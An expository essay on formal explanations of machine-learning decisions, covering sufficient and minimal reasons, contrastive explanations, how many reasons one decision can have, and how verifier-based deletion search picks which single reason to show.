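# Choosing among the many valid explanations of one model decision

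## What a sufficient reason is and why one decision can have several

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what a model does when the model is too complicated to read. Much of this work concerns single decisions, such as why a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, approved a loan or misclassified a photograph. One kind of explanation, called a sufficient reason, is a list of input features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Popular tools such as SHAP and LIME instead give every feature an importance score, which they estimate by sampling the model's behaviour around the input. A sufficient reason is stricter because one can prove or refute it. However, a decision often has several sufficient reasons.

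In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a lender's model. The model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. The applicant is 30, wants an education loan, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. The model approves the loan, and any one of the three conditions would have been enough, so the approval has three explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {bank}.

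### Sufficient, minimal, smallest

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input it decided on, and *S* for some set of features. Then *S* is a **sufficient set** if

for all permitted inputs *y*: if *y* agrees with *x* on every feature in *S*, then *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*).

For the loan, every combination of values counts as permitted.

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. Of the sixteen subsets of the four loan features, thirteen are sufficient, including the set of all four, which is sufficient for any decision of any model. The set {age, credit} is also sufficient, although credit alone would be enough. To rule out such unnecessary features, one can require a **minimal reason**, a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is dropped. Only three of the thirteen sets are minimal. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues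 (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, one can check that a sufficient set is minimal by removing its features one at a time, without trying every possible subset. For example, {age, purpose} is minimal because neither feature can be dropped. Without purpose, the applicant could be a 30-year-old who wants a car and has neither the score nor the savings, and the model would refuse. Without age, the applicant could be an 18-year-old student who also lacks both, and the model would again refuse.

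A minimal reason need not be short. {age, purpose} has two features where {credit} has one, yet neither of its features is superfluous. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which fixing a classifier's first feature settles the class, and so does fixing the second and third together, but neither of those two is enough alone. A **smallest reason** is a minimal reason with the fewest features. There can be more than one, as with {credit} and {bank}. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or below. For the input (3, 2), fixing either number guarantees the output, so the only two minimal reasons are the same size.

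A reason also contains less information than a rule. It fixes features at their actual values, so {credit} means that a score of exactly 750 guarantees the decision, but it doesn't include the threshold of 700.

### What would have to change

People often want to know why they got one outcome instead of another. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) formally answers that question with a **contrastive explanation**, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while all other features stay as they are. To overturn the loan approval, every ground for it must be removed. The credit score and bank balance must both fall, and either the age or the purpose must change so that the education ground no longer holds. The contrastive explanations are therefore {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}.

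Changing the original applicant's age, score and balance can change the decision but does not guarantee it. An applicant aged 18 with a score of 600 and a balance of 10,000 would be refused, but one aged 40 with a score of 800 and a balance of 70,000 would not, although both differ from the original applicant in exactly these three features. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) emphasize the difference between enabling a change and guaranteeing one, and they define a separate type of explanation for the guarantee.

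The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every minimal reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, all the features in that contrastive explanation would be free to change, so the decision could change and the reason would not be sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues proved the exact relation in 2020, building on Reiter's work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s. The minimal reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. In the loan case, {credit} and {bank} each overlap both contrastive explanations, while {age} overlaps only one and needs {purpose} to overlap the other. Deriving the contrastive explanations from the reasons requires the **family of reasons**, that is, all the minimal reasons of the decision. Someone who knows only {credit} can work out that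 any reversal must involve the credit score, but not what else it would take.

Huang and colleagues define two further terms for single features that also depend on the whole family of reasons. A **necessary feature** appears in every minimal reason, and a **relevant feature** appears in at least one. No feature appears in all three loan reasons, so none is necessary, but each of the four features appears in at least one, so all are relevant. If the application form also asked for a postcode, which the rule ignores, the postcode would be irrelevant. A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, meaning that changing it alone can flip the decision. Since no feature is necessary here, the applicant would still have received the loan if any one feature had been different.

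### Where the several reasons come from

Under the lender's rule, the applicant qualifies on three grounds joined by "or", and each ground yields a reason. A decision can also have several reasons without separate grounds. Another example in Huang and colleagues is a majority vote, a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no features are "yes". If all three are "yes", any two are enough, so the decision has three overlapping reasons and again no necessary feature. This case is probably the better guide to neural networks, which add up weighted evidence. When there is more evidence than the decision requires, different parts of it may each be enough.

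The number of minimal reasons also varies between decisions of the same model. Suppose the lender's model refuses a 30-year-old who wants a car loan and has a credit score of 600 and a bank balance of 10,000. That refusal has one minimal reason, {purpose, credit, bank}, and all three features are necessary. Her age is not included because being 30 could only have helped her. If the model refuses an 18-year-old with the same application, there are two minimal reasons, because either his age or his purpose is enough to block the education ground. Every decision has at least one minimal reason, since one can start with the full set of features, which is always sufficient, and remove features until every remaining one is needed.

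### Which inputs count as permitted

Allowing every input is harmless when the model has four features and a visible rule. For a neural network, the choice of which inputs to allow matters, because the same decision has different sufficient reasons depending on that choice.

The strictest choice is to count every possible input. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification (2026)*, a paper on using logic to explain neural networks, does this by letting each feature outside the reason take any value between its lowest and its highest. This gives the strongest possible guarantee, but it includes inputs that could never occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints (2024)* therefore counts only feasible inputs, those that respect known constraints on the features. This restriction can change which reasons are sufficient. If nobody aged 20 or under can apply for a loan,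 the loan's purpose becomes sufficient without age, and age drops out of every reason even though the model has not changed.

A second choice is a small region around the input, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how much this can change the reason. The paper's model has three numerical features and outputs 1 when the first is strictly between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. The input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, the only reason contains all three, because a large enough change in any one of them flips the output. Suppose instead that only inputs within distance 1 are allowed, where the distance is the sum of the changes in the three features. The reason then shrinks to the first feature alone, because when it is held at 1, the other two can add up to at most 3, and their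 sum would have to exceed 4 to flip the output.

Small regions are appealing partly for practical reasons. A neural network verifier is a program that either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or returns a counterexample, and sufficiency is such a property. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the bounded region as the more feasible version of the task. However, a result for a small region describes robustness and can be uninformative about the model's policy. If the loan application can change only slightly, so that the score stays above 700 throughout the region, the approval holds without fixing any features, and the minimal reason is the empty set.

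The third choice is to replace all features outside the set with fixed baseline values and check whether the decision stays the same. This takes one run of the model. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, find it natural where a value already stands for "missing", as the mask token does in language models trained to fill in hidden words. Elsewhere, the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline applicant has 55,000 in the bank, the empty set is again sufficient for the loan approval. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can also now make it insufficient. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two features are equal, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The empty set is sufficient because the baseline's features are equal, but the first feature alone is not, because holding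 it fixed gives (1, 0), which changes the output.

Bassan and colleagues also describe a weaker version of these definitions, in which the other features follow a probability distribution and the decision only has to stay the same with high probability. They point out a problem with testing a set by mixing the input's values with values from elsewhere. The mixed inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its behaviour on them can be misleading about which features matter on ordinary inputs. I would not call any of these choices the correct one, but a reason has no definite meaning unless we specify which inputs are permitted.

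### From prime implicants to sufficient reasons

The idea of a sufficient reason comes from Boolean logic, where an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true. An implicant is prime if no smaller part of it is enough to make the formula true. Quine and McCluskey used prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas, and AI researchers later used them to diagnose faulty devices.

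Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain the decisions of classifiers. They translated a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every input, then looked for the prime implicants that fit a given case. They found that one decision could have several. One student in their university admissions example has work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and no earlier application. Any of three combinations is enough to admit her: work experience and grades; work experience, the exam and the first-time application; or grades, the exam and the first-time application. Their second classifier used sixteen votes to label a congressman a Republican. That decision had 30 such explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each.

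Later in 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks. They wrote the network as a set of constraints and used a solver to check whether a given set of features entails the output. They treated the task as abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) introduced the name "sufficient reason" and the concept of the **complete reason**, which is the logical "or" of all minimal reasons for a decision.

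The literature uses several names for these concepts. A minimal reason may be called a PI-explanation (for prime implicant), an abductive explanation (AXp), or a sufficient reason, though some authors use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, minimal or not. A sufficient set is also called a weak AXp, and a smallest reason is called a minimum or cardinally minimal explanation. Contrastive explanations are called CXps and sometimes "necessary reasons", which is confusing because Darwiche and Hirth use "necessary reason" for a minimal reason when it is the only one for a decision.

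### One true reason out of three

Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only where a decision has a single sufficient reason. The loan approval has three: age and purpose together, credit score, and bank balance. By their standard, nobody may say that the lender's model approved the loan because of the credit score, or because of anything else short of the complete reason, which joins all three with "or". A lender who gives only one of these reasons invites people to make that claim.

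Each of the three reasons is true and would pass any check of its sufficiency, but each gives a different impression of the model. This matters to an overseer, meaning anyone who has to judge a model from its explanations, such as an auditor, a regulator, a developer or the applicant herself. An overseer shown {age, purpose} would take the model for a student loan scheme with an age limit, and would start asking questions if she worried about age discrimination. {credit} looks like ordinary lending based on past repayment, and {bank} looks like a preference for people who already have money. Biradar and colleagues note that a user can infer little from {age, purpose} alone. She can conclude that those two features played a large part, but not whether the other features played any part, or whether age mattered more than the credit score, which would have secured the loan on its own.

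## How many reasons one decision has

The loan approval has three minimal reasons, and the decision by Shih, Choi and Darwiche's classifier to label the congressman a Republican has 30. The loan model has four features and the congressman classifier has sixteen, while a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. The number of minimal reasons is limited because none of them can contain another. If one did, its extra features would be superfluous and it would not be minimal.

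### The most there can be

Sperner's theorem in combinatorics gives the largest number of sets that can be formed from *n* features without any set containing another. This limit is C(*n*, *n*/2), the number of ways to choose half of the features, rounding *n*/2 down if *n* is odd. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) apply the theorem to explanations in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

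The proof uses the *n*! orders in which the features can be listed. A minimal reason with *k* features fills the first *k* places in *k*!(*n* − *k*)! of these orders, because its own features can come in any order and so can the others. No order can begin with two different minimal reasons, since the shorter would then be part of the longer, so each order belongs to at most one reason. A reason with *k* features takes up 1/C(*n*, *k*) of all the orders, which is at least 1/C(*n*, *n*/2) because C(*n*, *k*) is largest when *k* is half of *n*. These shares add up to at most 1, so there are at most C(*n*, *n*/2) minimal reasons.

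A decision based on ten features can have at most 252 minimal reasons, and one based on twenty can have at most 184,756. Each further feature roughly doubles the limit. For the pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size, the limit has more than 15,000 digits.

Chockler and colleagues also give an example that reaches the limit. Their model outputs "yes" if at least half the pixels of an image are green, and the image is entirely green. If the image has twenty pixels, any ten guarantee the answer, but nine do not, because the other eleven could be another colour. Every set of ten pixels is therefore a minimal reason, which makes 184,756 minimal reasons. They are all the same size, so preferring short reasons would not narrow the choice. A single artificial neuron can implement this model, since it only counts green pixels and compares the total with a threshold.

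Most decisions will fall well short of the limit. For the congressman's sixteen votes it is 12,870, against the 30 reasons he actually had.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each leading to another question or to a final class. The path an input takes is already an explanation, which gives trees a reputation for being easy to interpret, but it can contain superfluous features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives a small tree that recognises one kind of orchid. For one flower, the path runs through all four features: scent, number of leaves, flower size and growth habit. This classification has two minimal reasons. One consists of scent and growth habit, and the other consists of number of leaves, flower size and growth habit.

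In larger trees, one decision can have an enormous number of reasons even when every path is short. In one construction by Audemard and colleagues, every question is about a different feature, all paths are equally long, and each of the last questions has one answer that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". Suppose an input's answers to all of the last questions lead to "yes", including those on paths it does not follow. At any question higher up, there are then two ways to guarantee a "yes". One is to fix the answer to that question and add a reason from the branch it leads to. The other is to leave the question open and combine a reason from each branch. If each branch has *r* reasons, the tree above them has *r* + *r*² reasons. A single question has one reason, so the number grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 with each added level. The tree with 3,263,442 reasons has 63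 features, but each input goes through only six questions.

The paper's general formula gives a lower bound on the number of minimal reasons. For *n* features and a tree of depth log₂(*n* + 1), the bound is (3/2)^((*n*+1)/2), rounded down. With 31 features the bound is 656, while the exact number is 1,806. Audemard and colleagues state the bound for every input, but this seems too strong. If a question's two branches would classify the input differently, every reason must include the answer to that question. With three features, such an input has only one minimal reason, but the bound is two.

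A decision can also have exponentially many smallest reasons. The second construction is a tree shaped like a chain. At each link, "yes" leads further along the chain and "no" leads to a side question about another feature. The input has the answer "yes" to every question. At each link, a reason can either fix the answer on the chain, so that the input stays on it, or fix the answer to the side question, so that leaving the chain does not change the decision. Either option uses one feature. With *n* features there are (*n* − 1)/2 links, and so 2^((*n*−1)/2) smallest reasons. For 21 features this gives 1,024 smallest reasons, each with 11 features.

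These trees are artificial, but Audemard and colleagues also trained trees on 90 public datasets and counted the minimal reasons for up to 100 test inputs per tree. To count the reasons without listing them, they translated each problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution per reason. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no features in the tree (mean) | Minimal reasons (median) | Smallest reasons (median) | Necessary features (median) | Relevant features (median) |
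|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Contraceptive choice | 89 | 20.5 | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| Spam email | 265 | 15,712 | 4 | 9 | 68 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 251 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 8 | 93.5 |
| Loans | 1,131 | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 8 | 226 |

A typical loan decision has over 459 trillion minimal reasons, although a typical reason has only 16 features. Audemard and colleagues attribute such numbers to the gap between the number of necessary features and the number of relevant ones. Eight features are necessary, meaning they appear in every reason, while the others come from a pool of more than two hundred and can replace one another in many combinations. Reasons for the same decision can also differ greatly. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 reasons, and the two that the paper prints side by side differ in many pixels.

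There were far fewer smallest reasons, with a median between two and four for most of the datasets reported in detail. The exponential result for smallest reasons is therefore a worst case that was rare for these trees, though for a few inputs the search found more than 10,000 smallest reasons and stopped.

The totals are probably so large partly because of how the trees represent numbers. The training algorithm turns a numerical column such as income into several yes-or-no features, one for each threshold the tree uses, and the count treats these features as unrelated. Two reasons can therefore be counted separately even if they differ only in the income threshold. The totals are also specific to trees, and a neural network trained on the same loan data could have more or fewer reasons.

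### One set for the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares single decisions with the model as a whole. It calls a set of features globally sufficient if any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output, whatever the values are. Every model has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, while a single decision can have on the order of 2^*n*/√*n* minimal reasons, which is how fast Sperner's limit grows.

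To see why, suppose that *S* and *T* are both globally sufficient, and take two inputs *x* and *y* that agree on the features *S* and *T* share. A third input can copy *x* on *S* and *y* on *T*, because *x* and *y* agree wherever the two sets overlap. This input gets the same output as *x*, since they agree on *S*, and the same output as *y*, since they agree on *T*. So *x* and *y* get the same output, and the shared features are globally sufficient by themselves. There cannot be two different minimal sets, because their shared features would form a smaller sufficient set.

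The argument fails for a single decision. {credit} and {bank} are each sufficient for the loan approval, but their intersection is the empty set, which does not guarantee approval. Suppose the model approves applicant *x* and refuses applicant *y*. An applicant with *x*'s credit score and *y*'s bank balance would get the loan because of the score. We can't conclude anything about *y* from this, because {bank} guarantees approval only at *x*'s balance of 60,000.

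The single global set is also much less specific. For the lender's model it contains all four features, because each can decide the outcome for some applicant. Bassan and colleagues prove that, in general, a feature is in the global set exactly when it is necessary for at least one decision. An overseer could learn from the set that the model never uses the postcode, but not why it approved this applicant.

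### Counts in image classifiers

For image classifiers, most of the evidence comes from searching for reasons and testing them, rather than from proofs. The usual test is to keep the part of the image proposed as a reason, replace the rest with a fixed colour or a blur, and run the classifier on the result.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple explanations of how a network called VGGNet classified 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 squares. A set of squares counted as an explanation if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence with everything else blacked out, and if no smaller part of the set was enough. The 49 squares have too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used beam search, which starts from the squares that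 look most important, adds one square at a time, and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. In a photograph of a goldfinch, the search found three different regions that were each enough for a confident classification.

With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image if no two may share a square, and 4.51 if they may share one. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a later summary of the group's work, reports that only about 30% of images have more than one explanation, again with one shared square allowed.

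The 30% figure agrees with a breakdown in the first paper, where 59% of images had one explanation and 31% had between two and five. The averages are harder to reconcile with that breakdown. A few images with dozens of explanations could raise the average to 4.51, but the reported variance of 7.22 is too small for that. The paper also gives three as the most common number of explanations, although the most common number in the breakdown is one, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 30% figure is therefore safer to rely on than the average of five in the paper's conclusion.

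Chockler and colleagues built MULTEX, a tool that works with individual pixels instead of a grid. It first estimates how much each pixel contributes to the classification. It then places circular windows at random, enlarges or moves each one until the visible part is enough for the network to choose the original class, and removes unnecessary pixels. The researchers compared it with the beam search on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, using another network, ResNet50, and allowing no overlap between explanations. When an explanation had to keep 90% of the original confidence, MULTEX found more than one for 48% of the images and the beam search for 30%. On two other image collections, MULTEX found more than one for 36% and 45% of the images. When the original class only had to remain the most likely one, it found more than one for 92% of the ImageNet images.

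One of their examples shows why the extra explanations matter to an overseer. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three regions that were each enough for this label. Two contained part of the racket. The third was part of the player's shorts, which the network labelled "racket" with slightly higher confidence than either of the others. Someone who had seen only one of the first two regions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

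### Why the counts are not comparable

The figures 30%, 48% and 92% measure different quantities, because each depends on what the researchers accept as an explanation. The jump from 48% to 92% comes entirely from a change in the required confidence. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the most likely class can have very low confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. A tiny region of the photograph still gets that label, but with confidence 0.04.

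The size of the features has an even larger effect. In the green image, twenty separate pixels give 184,756 minimal reasons. Grouping the same pixels into ten blocks of two reduces this to 252, because any five blocks are enough. Grouping them into four blocks of five reduces it to six, because any two blocks are enough. The model, the image and the decision are the same each time. A grid of 49 squares therefore cannot give the same count as a search over pixels.

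A ban on overlap can hide nearly all of the explanations. Each explanation for the green image covers half of it, so a tool that allows no overlap would report only two of the 184,756. The ban also favours methods that find small regions, because these leave more room for other explanations. MULTEX's explanations covered about 8% of the image on average, against about 14% for the beam search.

The searches are also incomplete. In the comparison, both tools stopped at ten explanations per image. Shitole and colleagues found an average of 4.18 explanations when they kept three candidates at each step and 4.51 when they kept fifteen, so the narrower search had missed some. The number of explanations found is therefore a minimum by the chosen test, and a decision with only one known explanation may have others.

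The last difference is that these tools fill the rest of the image in only one way, while a strict count would allow all permitted values. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a small part of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug" against a masked background, but uncovering a few more pixels of the same photograph changes the label to a kind of newt. The small part passes the masking test, but it would not be sufficient if the other pixels could vary freely. The choice of replacement matters too. Shitole and colleagues could explain more images with a given number of squares when they blurred the rest than when they blacked it out. They suspect that black areas create artificial edges that disturb the network.

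The masked count can be higher or lower than the strict one. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its three features are on, and all three are on. If masking switches a feature off, each feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1, which makes three explanations. The only minimal reason in the strict sense is the set of all three, because changing any feature changes the output. In the loan approval, the masked count is lower. If the baseline applicant has ample savings, the empty set is the only masked explanation, although the decision has three strict reasons. Sperner's limit still applies to both counts, since it requires only that no set contains another.

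### Ruling out impossible inputs

The number of reasons also changes if one permits only inputs that can occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021) illustrate this in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* with a company that shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The model accepts anyone who took knowledge representation together with either logic or probability. It also accepts anyone who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic.

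A model accepts a student who took all four courses: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. If every combination of courses is possible, the decision has two minimal reasons, {logic, knowledge representation} and {knowledge representation, probability}. But the university requires every student to take probability or logic. It also requires probability for artificial intelligence, and either artificial intelligence or logic for knowledge representation. Anyone who took knowledge representation must therefore also have taken logic or probability. The model accepts such a student in either case, so {knowledge representation} is sufficient alone and replaces both reasons.

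Gorji and Rubin prove that such constraints never make the shortest reason longer. A set that guarantees the decision for all inputs also guarantees it for fewer inputs, so it either remains minimal or contains a smaller reason. The number of reasons can still increase. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two features are both on, and both are on in the input being explained. The only minimal reason contains both features. If the two features always have the same value in practice, either one is enough, so there are two minimal reasons. The global set is no longer unique either, because each feature alone determines every output. The proof of uniqueness relies on an input that mixes the values of two others, which the constraint can rule out.

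It is debatable whether those two reasons should count as two, since they apply to exactly the same possible inputs. Gorji and Rubin treat such reasons as equivalent. They trained a decision tree on medical data to predict how patients would recover from a head injury. One patient's prediction had eight minimal reasons when they required each patient to belong to exactly one age group, and likewise for the other categories, but only one when they ignored these constraints. Merging equivalent reasons reduced the eight to two. One names the patient's age group, and the other rules out two other age groups. The first is shorter and the second covers more patients, and Gorji and Rubin see no general basis for preferring either.

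In their other case study, a tree classifies finished games of noughts and crosses as won or not won by X. For a board on which X has filled the top row, there are eight minimal reasons if any combination of features is possible. The number rises to 11 when no cell may hold both an X and an O, and to 46 when the board must also be reachable by legal play. No two of the 46 are equivalent. One consists of three empty cells and an O in a corner, which on any legal board guarantee that the tree classifies the game as won by X.

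## Showing the first reason the search finds

A decision can have billions of minimal reasons, but the usual tools for neural networks compute one and stop. Which one they return depends on how they search.

### Testing a set with a verifier

Finding a minimal reason requires testing whether a set of features *S* is sufficient. For a neural network, a verifier checks whether any permitted input agrees with *x* on *S* but gets a different decision. If none does, *S* is sufficient. Otherwise, the verifier returns such an input, which shows one way the decision could change.

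Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example network with three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it chooses class 2. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient, one fixes both at 1 and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. A neuron that adds up the three inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the rest of the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the network chooses it for all of these inputs, and the two features are sufficient.

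Ranges calculated in this way are often wider than the true ones, so an overlap is inconclusive. When the ranges overlap, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how a verifier picks one such neuron, treats the positive and zero cases separately, and calculates tighter ranges for each. If a case is still unresolved, the verifier splits another neuron. Every split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

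Sampling is much faster but misses counterexamples. In an experiment by Bassan and colleagues, Anchors, a popular tool that tests candidate sets on random samples, took about half a second per handwritten-digit image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard way to get from this test to a minimal reason is the deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018:

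```
S = all features
for each feature i, in some order:
    query: can any permitted input that agrees with x
           on S without i change the decision?
    if the verifier proves that none can, remove i from S
    otherwise, keep i in S
return S
```

The algorithm makes one verifier call per feature, so an image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls. It never has to recheck a feature it has kept, because *S* was not sufficient without that feature and *S* only shrinks afterwards, so the feature is still needed at the end. Each kept feature also comes with the counterexample that showed it was needed.

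Testing each feature separately and then dropping all those that pass is not a valid shortcut. In the loan approval, any one of the four features can be dropped while the other three stay fixed, but dropping all four removes the guarantee of approval.

Suppose the algorithm goes through the loan features in the order age, purpose, credit, bank. It drops age because the other three still guarantee the approval, then purpose because credit and bank still do, and then credit because the bank balance is enough. It has to keep bank, so it returns {bank}. In the order credit, bank, age, purpose, it drops credit and then bank, because age and purpose together still guarantee the approval. It cannot drop either of these, so it returns {age, purpose}. The model and the applicant are the same both times, and every answer from the verifier is correct.

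### All 24 orders

Four features can come in 24 orders. The algorithm returns {age, purpose} only if credit and bank both come before age and purpose, which happens in four orders. In the other twenty, it returns whichever of credit and bank comes later, so it returns {credit} in ten orders and {bank} in ten. A random order therefore returns {age, purpose} one time in six, although it is one of three reasons. The algorithm is less likely to return a longer reason because dropping any one of its features rules it out.

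A random order can still find a longer reason most of the time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a special feature is on or if at least two of 99 ordinary features are on, and all 100 are on. The special feature is a reason by itself, and so is each of the 4,851 pairs of ordinary features. The algorithm returns the special feature only if at most one other feature comes after it, which happens in 2% of random orders. The other 98% return a pair, even though the special feature is 99 times as likely to be returned as any particular pair.

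Whoever sets the order can obtain any minimal reason by putting its features last. The algorithm then drops every other feature, because the reason still guarantees the decision, and keeps the remaining features, because the reason is minimal. Whoever sets the order can also exclude any single feature that isn't necessary by putting it first, because all other features are still fixed when the algorithm tests it.

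### How tools choose the order

Ignatiev and colleagues first went through the pixels of handwritten digits from the top left to the bottom right. The algorithm dropped pixels at the top of the image while those at the bottom were still fixed, so the reasons were mostly pixels near the bottom. They called these reasons correct but unhelpful to some users. When they started with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, they got other valid reasons for the same decisions.

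Later tools usually base the order on the network's behavior. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence falls, and tries to drop the pixels with the least effect first. The pixels with the most effect come last and are the most likely to stay in the reason. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the average reason had 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. On photographs of traffic signs the difference was smaller, 357 pixels against 384.

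The sensitivity score can be computed in different ways. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues set each pixel to zero. For digits, they inverted each pixel's brightness instead, because most of the background is already zero. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which presents the successor VeriX+, derives the sensitivities from ranges like those in the three-input example. De Palma and colleagues rank pixels by how far each could reduce the lead of the chosen class over its closest rival. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which computes a related kind of explanation, the user names the rival class and the tool ranks pixels by their sensitivity towards it. For a stop sign, the user might name a 60 km/h sign, because that mistake would be especially dangerous.

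These rankings are designed to produce short reasons, and they often do. In a test on MNIST by Bassan and colleagues, the reasons averaged 153 pixels when they ordered the pixels by sensitivity, 176 when they used SHAP-style importance scores, and 231 when they went through the image in sequence. But a ranking of single features can miss how features substitute for one another. For the loan approval, changing any one feature leaves the decision unchanged, so all four have a sensitivity of zero. The result then depends on how the software breaks ties, perhaps by the order of the columns in the data file. A network's confidence is continuous, so exact ties are rare, but when there is more evidence than the decision requires, the differences between features may be small and a poor guide to which of them belong together in a reason.

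### Making the search faster

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks that classified only two digits and had a single layer of 15 or 20 hidden neurons. Even so, finding one reason took 53 seconds on average. Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the number of verifier calls or the time each one takes.

VeriX+ tests features in batches. If the verifier proves that a batch can be left out of the reason, one call replaces many; if not, the tool halves the batch and tries again. This saves time but returns the same reason as testing features one at a time, because the order does not change. VeriX+ also offers a second search method, adapted from the QuickXplain algorithm, that changes both the size of the reason and the search time.

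Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each call needs with a method called abstraction and refinement. They merge neurons that behave similarly and widen the ranges to cover the error this causes. If a set is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. In a simplified version of their three-input example, all three hidden neurons are merged. With the second and third features fixed, the ranges are 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. These don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the method refines the network by separating one neuron from the other two. The ranges become 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third feature is sufficient alone.

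They tested the method on a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons and on two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. The average time per reason fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for small photographs of objects, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. If both searches finish, abstraction and refinement returns the same reason as the deletion algorithm, provided they use the same order. With a time limit of 100 seconds per digit, it had narrowed the reason to an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard search.

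FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, drops many features at once, and they say it doesn't need an order. They point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show. FAME calculates how much each feature could, at most, reduce the chosen class's lead over each rival class. It can drop any group of features if, for every rival, these reductions add up to no more than the lead.

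One of the paper's examples has two rivals, with budgets of 10 and 20. Dropping the first feature uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, dropping the second uses 7 and 4, and dropping the third uses 3 and 3. FAME starts by dropping the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. This is the third, which uses 30% of the first budget. By the same rule, it would drop the first feature next and keep the second, because dropping all three would use 12, which exceeds the first budget. Dropping the first and second features instead would also have fit both budgets, using 9 and 12, and would have left the third as the reason. FAME replaces the fixed order with a rule based on budget use, which still selects one reason among several. It also tests the features left at the end one by one, in a set order.

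The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks. The last column gives the results when VeriX+ removes any superfluous features FAME leaves.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
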